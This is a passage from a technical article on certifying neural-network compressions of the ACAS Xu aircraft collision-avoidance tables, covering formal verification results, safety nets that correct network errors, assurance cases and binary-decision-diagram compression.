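The proofs also cover less than the wording suggests, and a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice on almost all inputs. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and on an almost exactly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. That is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range. Property 6 covers a wide range of distances and speeds, but only headings within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite. Property 7 covers its network's entire input range, but it is one of the two properties on which Reluplex ran out of time.

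Engineers can answer this objection by deriving the properties from the way aircraft move instead of picking them one at a time. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the region in which each advisory is safe and approximated its boundaries with straight lines so that Reluplex could handle them. They then checked whether their networks, trained on a made-up collision-avoidance policy, ever issued an advisory outside that advisory's safe region, and found thousands of cases.

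### Local robustness

Sensors are imprecise, so a small change in the input should not normally change the advisory. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for x and for every input x′ that satisfies

max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ

where the maximum is over the five inputs. Using one δ for feet, radians and feet per second makes sense only if the inputs are on a common scale, as they usually are for a neural network. If each input's full range counted as 1, a δ of 0.05 would allow changes of about 3,000 feet in distance and 18 degrees in direction.

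Reluplex checked the robustness of one network at five arbitrary points, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. It proved the network robust at three of the points for every δ tested. At the other two, it proved robustness at δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample at δ = 0.05. Proofs took much longer for larger regions, and at one point the time rose from six seconds at δ = 0.01 to four hours at δ = 0.1.

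These results show that the advisory is constant around a few points, but it could still be wrong there. No useful network can be locally robust everywhere, because the advisory has to change somewhere between "turn left" and "turn right". An engineer therefore has to decide which inputs need robustness and how large δ should be at each one.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which limits how much the scores can differ between any two inputs that are within δ of each other. This suits a collision-avoidance network better, since scores can change gradually across a boundary where the advisory changes abruptly. The verifier has to check it over all inputs, using two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons. Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

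### Ten days of computing becomes minutes

Most of the leading verifiers now start by calculating limits on the network's output, and they split into cases only if those limits are too loose. The corrected altitude network shows why this works. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output is at most 1. Adding these limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove that y is less than 1.5. But between −1 and 1 the ReLU function also lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2. Since z₂ = −z₁ in the corrected network,

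y ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 + (−z₁ + 1)/2 = 1

and the property is proved without considering any cases. When the limits are still too loose, the verifier divides the input region, or splits one neuron, and calculates tighter limits for each part. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once.

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP has made the ACAS Xu networks a standard benchmark. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved them all the next year. Each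 proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, which settled the five queries on which Reluplex had timed out. Engineers can also run these checks in MathWorks' commercial deep-learning toolbox, for which the company provides a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

Not all of the 47 counterexamples are faults. Many probably concern property 2, whose failures Katz and colleagues had accepted. The competition also includes 15 queries that they had left out. Some of these check properties 3 and 4 when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation. Clear of conflict may well still be the right advisory in those cases.

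Verification still becomes harder as networks grow, but size is not the only factor. In the 2026 competition, the best tool solved all the ACAS Xu queries but only 80% of those on a set of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. In 2025, however, α,β-CROWN solved every query about a network with 138 million parameters, all of them about changes to particular images. It solved only 78% of the queries in the Relusplitter benchmark, even with three times the usual time limit. That benchmark rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but have more neurons whose case is undecided.

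This objection is weaker for surrogate models than for perception, because surrogates with few inputs can often be small. With the ACAS Xu networks, for instance, a verifier handles only about 13,000 parameters at a time. Verifiers can also handle some larger aviation networks. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, with up to 262,000 parameters and between 400 and 800 inputs. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 queries about them. Most of those queries, however, cover only the regions around individual data points, which are much easier to check than the full operational design domain.

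### From one advisory to a whole encounter

None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Each concerns a single output, but every advisory changes the aircraft's position, and that position becomes the input for the next advisory. Closed-loop verification therefore has to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move.

Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether their open-source systems could allow a near mid-air collision. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used verifiers to bound the network's scores in each cell, which showed which advisories it could issue there. They then calculated every cell the aircraft could reach next by following those advisories, and repeated the process. If no reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe under the assumptions about aircraft motion. They proved that networks for turns and networks for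 climbs and descents could both meet this standard. When they allowed the aircraft to move less predictably, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They could restore the guarantee by adding online costs or by making the system alert more readily.

The method can allow for sensor error, pilot delay and imprecise turns, but it needs a lot of computing. According to Bak and Tran, the analysis of the turning system covered 74 million cells and took 227 CPU hours. It used networks with half as many neurons per layer as the ACAS Xu networks, and fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. The calculation treats every position in a reachable cell as reachable, so it may produce a route to a collision that does not exist.

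Star-set methods can avoid this exaggeration. A star set describes a region as all the points

x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d

where c is a centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities limit how far the region extends in each combination of directions. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes only c and V, so the description remains exact. At a ReLU, the verifier cuts the set in two where z = 0 and continues with both pieces. If the aircraft's motion is also linear, it too changes only c and V. The drawback is that the number of pieces can grow with every cut. Bak and Tran note that researchers had applied star sets and similar methods to the closed-loop ACAS Xu system only for particular scenarios with small sets of starting positions. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes another approach, in which the reviewed studies represent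 the aircraft's motion by a second neural network and verify the two networks as one.

In a 2023 case study involving Collins Aerospace, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analyzed a single transition instead of a whole encounter. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a network that computes collision-avoidance flight plans. The network was not a surrogate model, because its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning instead of training it to copy a table. The researchers searched for conditions in which its output could take the aircraft from a safe state to an unsafe one, in geometries such as head-on approaches and overtaking. If no such transition exists, an encounter that starts safe stays safe however long it lasts. If Marabou finds one, someone still has to work out whether a real encounter could reach the state where it begins.

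Bak and Tran tried to prove the public ACAS Xu networks safe over their full range of speeds and angles. Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the method can run the network on each one instead of analysing its neurons. The search works backwards from the near mid-air collisions. For each one, it calculates where the aircraft would have been a second earlier under each advisory, and keeps only the states in which the network would have issued that advisory. It continues until no states remain or the aircraft are outside the system's range.

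With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collisions fell into 1,267,200 groups. The search found the collisions described earlier rather than a proof, and they also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. The networks can therefore steer an aircraft into a collision, even though Reluplex had proved properties 3 and 4 on them.

One of the collisions points to a fault in how the networks' inputs represent the intruder's position. After 159 seconds, the ownship collided with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the ownship. On that line the angle θ jumps from −π to π, so two nearly identical positions have very different inputs. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root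 cause. Julian and Kochenderfer's turning system describes the intruder's position by x and y coordinates, which have no such jump.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when they restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The system was unsafe at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. For the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, the method proved safety in about a minute, assuming ideal sensors and manoeuvres.

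The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs, unlike the original. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, but two fast aircraft meeting head-on can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. An applicant would need that extension and also have to allow for sensor noise, delays and intruders that turn.

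### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds the result of each operation, so the outcome can depend on the order of the operations. Near ten million, for example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent only whole numbers. If a program adds 0.4 to 10,000,000 twice, each sum rounds back to 10,000,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds to 10,000,001.

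Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They developed an efficient way to search for inputs to a trained network that violate a robustness property a verifier has reported as proved. They also constructed networks that make another kind of verifier give wrong results. Such errors could also invalidate Reluplex's proofs, because it uses rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

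Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers therefore ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed by no more than 10⁻⁴ received full points, but the organisers did not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that in such borderline cases no answer holds on every computer.

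The usual remedy for rounding error is to prove a slightly stronger property than necessary. If a verifier shows that the correct advisory's score is always better than the others by at least 0.01, and rounding can never change a score by more than 0.001, the advisory stays the same. Jia and Rinard say that a verifier must model rounding either accurately or conservatively, and PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding. The margin must cover rounding on the aircraft's computer as well as in the verifier, since the two may add numbers in different orders.

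If the inputs are rounded, as in Bak and Tran's method, engineers can instead run the network on the aircraft's own type of computer for every possible rounded input and obtain the exact outputs it will produce in flight. The network then acts as a large lookup table again, but takes up very little memory. This is practical only when the network has few inputs, and rounding usually makes the system perform slightly worse.

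### Verifiers have bugs too

A verifier is a complicated program, and an error in it could produce a false proof. A developer who relies on a tool's output in place of a check that DO-178C requires normally has to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is dependable for that purpose, and a research prototype has no such evidence.

The competition results justify this concern. In 2025, one benchmark contained only false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. On the ACAS Xu queries alone, three of the 13 tools gave at least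 one incorrect result, including nnenum, which had solved all 186 queries the year before.

Comparing the answers of several verifiers can help catch errors. The three best tools report the same number of true ACAS Xu queries. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Many of the tools also use the same mathematical methods, so they could make the same mistake.

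A better solution is for the verifier to output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For example, when the first neuron in the corrected altitude network is off and the second is on, y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5, which would imply 1.5 ≤ 1, a contradiction. A complete proof is a list of cases with a contradiction of this kind for each. The checker only has to confirm that the list covers every case and that the arithmetic is right.

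The developer could then qualify the small checker and leave the verifier unqualified. How the verifier was written would no longer matter. This is becoming a practical question, because Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write its code, came second overall in 2026 with no incorrect results. In 2017, Katz and colleagues planned to produce checkable proofs, and researchers have since built verifiers that do so. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal.

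## A network backed by a table of its own errors

If a surrogate model gave the same advisory as its lookup table for every input, all the evidence for the table's safety would also apply to the model. Training alone has not achieved this for ACAS Xu. Engineers can still match the table's advisories by finding every input on which the trained network is wrong and storing the correct advisory for each in a small extra table, called a safety net.

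In flight, an ordinary program called the check module looks for the current encounter in the safety net. If it finds an entry, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise, the system runs the network. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries and the network gets 980 of them right. The safety net stores the table's advisories for the other 20, so the combined system is right on all 1,000, however bad the network's 20 wrong answers were.

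This works only if the engineers find all the errors. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) searched for them with verifiers, which can also check the space between grid points. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, checked the networks at every grid point but not between them.

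### Checking the network box by box

Claire Pagetti, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, was on Damour's team and also belonged to a working group on certifying machine learning. In her slides for that group, *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (2022), she described ACAS Xu as the "simplest situation" because the network is a surrogate model and engineers already know the right answers.

The team trained several networks on the whole table and kept two. One had the same shape as the public ACAS Xu networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The other had four hidden layers that narrowed from 128 neurons to 16. Both learned the scores instead of just the best-scoring advisory. They performed worst at short range, where the advisories matter most. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are clear of conflict, but below 5,000 feet only 15% are, and most of the rest are strong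 turns. At very short range the scores for different advisories are also nearly equal, so a small error can change which advisory the network selects.

To find the errors, Damour and colleagues cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. With three variables (the intruder's distance, direction and heading), each box has eight corners. A box passes if

advisories the network can give anywhere in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives at the corners

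where ⊆ means that every advisory on the left also appears on the right. If the table orders a strong left turn at all eight corners, the network must order a strong left turn throughout the box. If some corners have a strong left turn and others a weak one, the network may give either, at any point in the box.

The team first ran a fast verifier, DeepPoly, on the boxes. DeepPoly can prove that a box passes but not that it fails, so the team gave the undecided boxes to Reluplex and another exact solver, Planet. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. Any box that failed went into the safety net.

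This check covers positions between grid points, but it can miss errors where the table's advisories change. Suppose the table's advisory is a weak left turn at one grid distance and clear of conflict at the distances on either side. Every box that touches this thin layer has both advisories among its corners, so a network that never gave the turn advisory would pass every check. The combined system would then disagree with the table at grid points, and the safety net would not correct it. This cannot happen in wider regions, because some of the boxes around each grid point have the same advisory at every corner. Engineers could catch these errors by also comparing the network with the table at the grid points, which is quick.

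### What the French figures cover

Damour and colleagues checked only encounters in which τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, is zero. They also fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. These restrictions left 304,000 boxes to check. They justified the fixed speeds by saying that these are the worst case most of the time and that the table's decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. Both reasons allow exceptions, so they cannot support an exact guarantee. ACAS Xu also has to handle aircraft flying more than twice as fast.

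With the speeds free to vary, they counted about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If each box took as long as before, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months per network on the same equipment. The actual time would probably be longer, since a five-dimensional box is harder to verify than a three-dimensional one. This estimate also excludes the other values of τ. Verifiers have become much faster since 2021, so this is more an argument about the amount of computation than about feasibility.

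The safety nets were small. The team stored each failed box as two opposite corners, which took six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. The failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for the public networks and about 4 kilobytes for each of the team's own, not counting the table entries that go with them. These sizes imply about 40,600 failed boxes for the public networks, or 13% of the total, and about 170 for each of the others. The public networks may have done worse partly because they were trained on an earlier version of the table.

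Later accounts give different sizes. Christensen and colleagues put the two safety nets at 162 and 39 kilobytes, which would mean that up to 6,750 boxes failed and almost 98% still passed. They report that the two networks agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its states. The disagreement rate can be higher than the box failure rate because it covers all speeds and the box check allows some errors at boundaries.

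The sizes quoted for the networks are harder to believe. Christensen and colleagues give 122 and 218 megabytes, and Boniol and colleagues estimate at least 65 megabytes for a set of networks with its safety net. Damour and colleagues put the 45 public networks at 150 megabytes, although their parameters need only 2.4 megabytes. Damour and colleagues' own two designs have about 13,300 and 11,700 parameters, or roughly 50 kilobytes per network, so 45 networks of either design would also fit in 2.4 megabytes.

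### The assurance case

A safety net does not fit neatly into DO-178C, so Damour and colleagues set out their reasoning as an assurance case. This is a structured argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Theirs has 120 elements and addresses the system-level objectives of ARP4754A. The main steps are:

1. The lookup table is part of an industry standard that the authorities recognise, so it can serve as the requirement.
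2. The network and the safety net must therefore both reproduce the table's decisions, and the check module must choose correctly between them.
3. The verifiers identify every box in which the network might not do so.
4. In those boxes, the check module switches to an extract from the table.

The check module and the safety net are conventional software, which developers can write and trace under DO-178C. Damour and colleagues point out that avionics designers regularly use an approved fallback to limit a less trusted component. The AFE 87 report recommends the same approach for machine learning.

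The assurance case also includes defeaters, which are circumstances in which a conclusion might be false. One is that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to show that the whole system conforms. The team responded with simulations that compare how the new system and the original tables behave in operation. If the agreement is exact, these simulations cannot show any difference, so they mainly serve to catch mistakes in the earlier steps.

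Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned this reasoning into reusable patterns and applied them to ACAS Xu. Damour's team had argued mostly from the existing system standard, but Gabreau and colleagues, several of whom had been on that team, organised the argument around the objectives of a machine-learning standard that SAE International and EUROCAE were still drafting. For each objective, they identified evidence from the development process, including verification results and measurements of the network's performance. According to Christensen and colleagues, the central claim is that exact agreement with the table amounts to exhaustive requirements-based verification. DO-178C testing has the same aim but can check only a sample of cases.

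Gabreau and colleagues describe their work as a free interpretation of the draft, and they warn that parts of the argument may have to change to match the final standard. The evidence in the assurance case also has the limits of the box check, since it covers only one pair of speeds and one value of τ.

### Checking every grid point

The German study compresses HCAS, which handles turns, and VCAS, which handles climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled these open-source systems on early versions of ACAS X. The study builds on *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a manifest, a file that lists the permitted inputs and the network and safety net that handle each one. A program can check the manifest for gaps and overlaps.

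The check module rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so engineers can test every input the network will ever receive. Bak and Tran's search for collisions also rounds inputs first. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed this step for networks that compress such tables.

HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network handles 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings:

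32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 grid points

Christensen and colleagues trained each network on all of these points, then ran it on the same points and compared its advisories with the table's. On average, the networks matched the table at 99.65% of points, which leaves about 188 errors per network. Each network's safety net consists of the points it got wrong and their correct advisories.

Suppose the intruder is 5,870 feet away, 12 degrees to one side, on a heading 170 degrees from the ownship's. The grid's nearest distances are 5,000 and 7,000 feet, and its angles are 9 degrees apart, so the check module rounds the encounter to 5,000 feet, 9 degrees and 171 degrees. It then searches the 188 entries for that point and, if it finds it, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, the network's advisory for that point is known to match the table's.

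| | Turns (HCAS) | Climbs and descents (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety nets | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a desktop processor, computing an advisory took 20 microseconds for turns and 46 microseconds for climbs and descents. The system has one second to do this.

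Because the safety net corrects every error, the choice of network affects only the size of the system. Christensen and colleagues compared 120 designs, training each one five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons did best, and larger ones gave less consistent results without improving the median. Training the network on the winning advisory alone, instead of on all the scores, helped most. In the smaller networks, it cut the median share of points in the safety net by at least a factor of ten. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tried this training on only one design.

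The average for climbs and descents can hide a bad network. It is consistent with eight of the nine networks making no errors and the ninth being wrong at a fifth of its points. Something like this may have happened, because the median share of errors was much lower for VCAS than for HCAS in the comparison of designs, but the average share in the final systems is six times as high for VCAS as for HCAS.

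The researchers suspect that many of the errors for turns come from the jump in the angles between −180 and 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran also thought had caused one of their collisions. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly there.

### Training and testing on the same data

Machine-learning engineers normally keep some data back for testing, because a network can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. Both teams instead used the whole table for training and for testing, and Damour and colleagues wrote that "for once overfitting is encouraged".

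Christensen and colleagues defend training on the whole table on the grounds that it is the entire function, not a sample of it. They describe the task as compression instead of generalisation. A teacher who sets an exam on ten multiplication facts keeps the questions secret because the ten answers stand for the rest of the tables. If the exam covered every fact the pupils would ever need, the teacher could share the questions, because a pupil who memorised all the answers would have learned everything required. Holding back part of the table from training would only make the network less accurate on those points and the safety net larger.

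This argument is sound for the German design because rounding ensures that the network receives only inputs the engineers have tested. It would not be enough for the French design, whose network also receives inputs between the grid points. A network that had memorised the grid could behave erratically between those points, so Damour and colleagues need their verifiers to rule that out.

The method also does not carry over to most other surrogate models, because it requires a reference function with a finite list of possible inputs, short enough to check in full. A simulation with continuous inputs has no such list unless its users round the inputs and accept the loss of accuracy, and the list soon becomes too long as the number of input variables grows.

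### Which EASA objectives the sweep could meet

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets numbered objectives for learning assurance. Christensen and colleagues argue that evaluating the network at every grid point provides evidence for eleven of them.

| Objectives | What EASA asks for | What the sweep provides |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs, and a check of that limit | No new inputs exist, so the difference is zero |
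| LM-09 | The model's performance on test data | An exact figure instead of an estimate |
| LM-10, IMP-11 | Verification against the requirements, before and after installation in the final software | A comparison with the table at every point |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Stable behaviour over the whole operational design domain | Results for every ordinary and extreme case on the grid |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Robustness in adverse conditions | The same results, plus a range check that detects inputs outside the grid |
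| LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirmation that verification is complete | An exact count of the points |

The case is strongest for LM-10 and IMP-11, because the system is required to issue the table's advisory and the engineers have checked this for every input the network can receive. LM-04 is harder for most neural networks to meet, because the limits that statistical theory provides are usually too loose to be useful. The engineers do not need the theory here, but EASA's June 2026 draft revision of the concept paper calls for one limit in advance and another after testing. Christensen and colleagues accept that the advance limit cannot yet be obtained for large networks, so the sweep would meet only the requirement for a limit after testing.

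The claims about stability and robustness are weaker. A complete list of correct answers shows how the system behaves at each grid point, but not whether neighbouring answers are sensibly related. The combined system has every abrupt change that the table has, and a small sensor error near one of them can still change the advisory from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. An applicant could reasonably reply that these abrupt changes are a property of the reference function, but the evidence for robustness would then have to come from the table's own safety assessment.

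For the objectives that begin with IMP, the engineers would also need to repeat the sweep on the aircraft's computer, because different rounding there could cause an error that the safety net has no entry for. At the desktop speeds, the sweep would take under a minute for all 2.2 million turn points and about half an hour for the 36.5 million climb and descent points.

### Between the grid points

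The German guarantee covers an encounter only after it has been rounded to a grid point, and real encounters nearly always lie between grid points. At 21,000 feet, rounding the direction by 4.5 degrees shifts the intruder's calculated position about 1,650 feet sideways, more than three times the horizontal threshold for a near mid-air collision.

How much this matters depends on what the original system does between grid points, and accounts differ. Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate the scores, blending the values at neighbouring points, and describe their own rounding as a deliberate departure. Boniol and colleagues write that ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point. If so, the safety net reproduces the table's advisory everywhere within the grid's range.

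If the original interpolates, the two systems can disagree. Suppose a left turn scores 10 and clear of conflict scores 4 when the intruder is at 5,000 feet, and the scores are 5 and 6 at 7,000 feet. A system that rounds to the nearest grid point switches from the turn to clear of conflict at 6,000 feet, while one that interpolates switches at about 6,714 feet. Between those distances, the original system would order a turn and the version with the safety net would not, even though both are right at every grid point.

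The same example shows a problem whichever account is correct. ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by adding up the scores of several likely states. If the intruder is equally likely to be at either distance, the table's scores total 15 for the turn and 10 for clear of conflict, so the system orders the turn. The German networks learned only the winning advisory in each state, so each option gets one vote and the result is a tie. Christensen and colleagues say that discarding the scores does not change the system's behaviour at the grid points. This is true for a single intruder at a known position, but the scores also matter when there are several intruders or when the designers use online costs. Networks trained on the scores, like Damour's, still produce them, but neither team's check ensures that they match the table's.

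### Would it work at full size?

HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion states per network, four orders of magnitude more than HCAS. They therefore present the sizes they report as a demonstration of the method, not a forecast for a certified system.

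That estimate assumes a much finer grid for speed than the published ACAS Xu tables use. The tables that Boniol and colleagues describe have 12 values for each speed, which gives about 9 million states for each combination of τ and previous advisory, 167 times as many as HCAS. A sweep of all 450 million states would take only a few hours at the speed the German study reached on a desktop computer.

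Memory is the tighter limit. A compact entry in the safety net would need 21 bytes, four for each of the five inputs and one for the advisory. The safety nets would take up about 33 megabytes if the networks were wrong as rarely as those for HCAS, and roughly 400 megabytes at the error rates reported for Damour's networks. The networks would have to be right in almost 99% of states for the safety nets to fit within the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for existing avionics.

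It is also unclear how much the networks contribute. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller than ACAS Xu, and the 4 GiB includes the scores. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the advisories for the same grid, in a fixed order so that the system can find each one by its position. One HCAS network and its safety net compare with such a list as follows:

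| Contents | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Network: 21,105 parameters at 4 bytes each | 84,420 |
| Safety net: 188 entries at about 210 bytes each | 39,480 |
| Network and safety net together | 123,900 |
| Plain list: 53,792 advisories at 1 byte each | 53,792 |

The plain list is less than half the size and is correct at every grid point without training. For VCAS, it would take up about 35 MiB, compared with 222.83 MiB for the networks and safety nets. Most of that difference arises because the researchers stored the safety net at about 280 bytes per entry. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB, but a plain list using half a byte per advisory, enough to distinguish VCAS's nine options, would need only about 17 MiB.

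The networks could save more storage at the scale of the published ACAS Xu tables. A list of those tables' advisories would take about 170 megabytes at three bits each, and networks as accurate as those for HCAS would reduce that by a factor of about five. However, discarding the scores would already have reduced the storage from 4.7 gigabytes to 170 megabytes, a factor of nearly 30.

Christensen and colleagues note that even their worst network would be certifiable, because the safety net would absorb all its errors. By the same reasoning, a program that always output "clear of conflict" would be certifiable with a larger safety net. The guarantee comes from the comparison with the table, so it would hold for any compression method that passed that comparison.

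## Exact compression without a neural network

If a conventional method compressed the table without error, engineers could drop the neural network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu turn tables in this way using binary decision diagrams, a data structure that chip designers have long used to check circuits. The diagrams give the table's advisory at every grid point. They need no training, so an applicant would have no learning process to justify.

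### How a binary decision diagram works

To use a binary decision diagram, a program answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each answer determines the next question, until the program reaches a result. Suppose a system should order a turn when the intruder is closing and is either near or straight ahead.

| Near? | Closing? | Turn if not ahead | Turn if ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
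| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A full decision tree that asks "near?", "closing?" and "ahead?" in that order contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 questions. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives three rules for shrinking such a tree without changing any result:

1. Keep only one copy of each final result.
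2. If two copies of a question lead to the same places, merge them.
3. If both answers to a question lead to the same place, delete the question.

In three of the four rows, the result does not depend on whether the intruder is ahead, so the third rule deletes that question there and leaves four questions in total. Asking in the order "near?", "ahead?", "closing?" leaves only three. If the intruder is near or ahead, the result depends only on whether it is closing, so both paths can share one copy of that question, whereas an ordinary decision tree would need two.

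The order of the questions matters far more in large diagrams. One of Bryant's examples has n pairs of bits, and the result is "yes" if both bits in any pair are 1. Asking about one pair at a time needs a diagram with 2n questions, but asking about the first bit of every pair before any second bit needs one with 2(2ⁿ − 1). For ten pairs, the diagrams have 20 and 2,046 questions respectively.

Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram for a fixed variable order. Engineers can therefore check whether two functions are identical by comparing their diagrams.

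### From a lookup table to a diagram

Boniol and colleagues first numbered the grid values of each variable in binary. The time τ and the two speeds take four bits each, and the distance and the two angles take six bits each, so 30 bits describe a state.

They used a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits, from 0111 to 1000. In Gray code, the same step goes from 0100 to 1100. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so giving them similar codes creates more questions that the software can merge.

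For each advisory, the researchers then built a diagram that outputs "yes" for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. The software searched for a better order of questions as it built the diagrams. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, this cut the size from 902,180 questions to 483,638. The improved order starts with the leading bits of the distance, angles and speeds, which roughly locate the encounter, and puts τ near the end. Boniol and colleagues infer that τ has little influence on the advisory, so splitting the neural networks by τ may have been a poor choice.

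They confirmed that every state belongs to exactly one advisory. This let them delete the largest of the five diagrams, because a state that matches none of the other four must have the fifth advisory. They then combined the four remaining diagrams into one and converted it to C code. They ran the code on every entry in the table, and its output matched each one.

Using one advisory as the default can hide invalid inputs. Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion patterns, but a table has only 90 million states, so about 92% of the patterns represent no state. If a fault elsewhere produced one of these patterns, the system could issue the default advisory without reporting an error. The software would need a separate check for invalid inputs.

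### Size and speed

The code for each table takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for the table itself. The code for all five tables takes up 11.9 megabytes, about a tenth of what Julian and colleagues considered small enough for existing avionics. The public neural networks are smaller, at about 0.5 megabytes per table, but they are not exact.

Much of the saving comes from discarding the scores. Boniol and colleagues suggest 94 megabytes per table, roughly one byte per state, as a fairer comparison. A plain list of advisories at three bits each would take 34 megabytes, 12 to 19 times the size of the diagrams.

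The researchers timed the largest diagram and the neural networks on 10 million random encounters per test. The times below are in microseconds.

| Platform | Diagram, average | Diagram, slowest | Network, average | Network, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 0.45 | 2,640 | 1.6 | 3,010 |
| BeagleBone Green | 7.4 | 5,786 | 514 | 16,358 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 2.9 | 1,064 | 72 | 5,267 |
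| RISC-V board | 5.4 | 404 | 279 | 4,574 |
| Kria KR260 | 3.1 | 188 | 199 | 1,400 |
| FPGA (ZCU102) | 1.4 | 2.2 | – | – |

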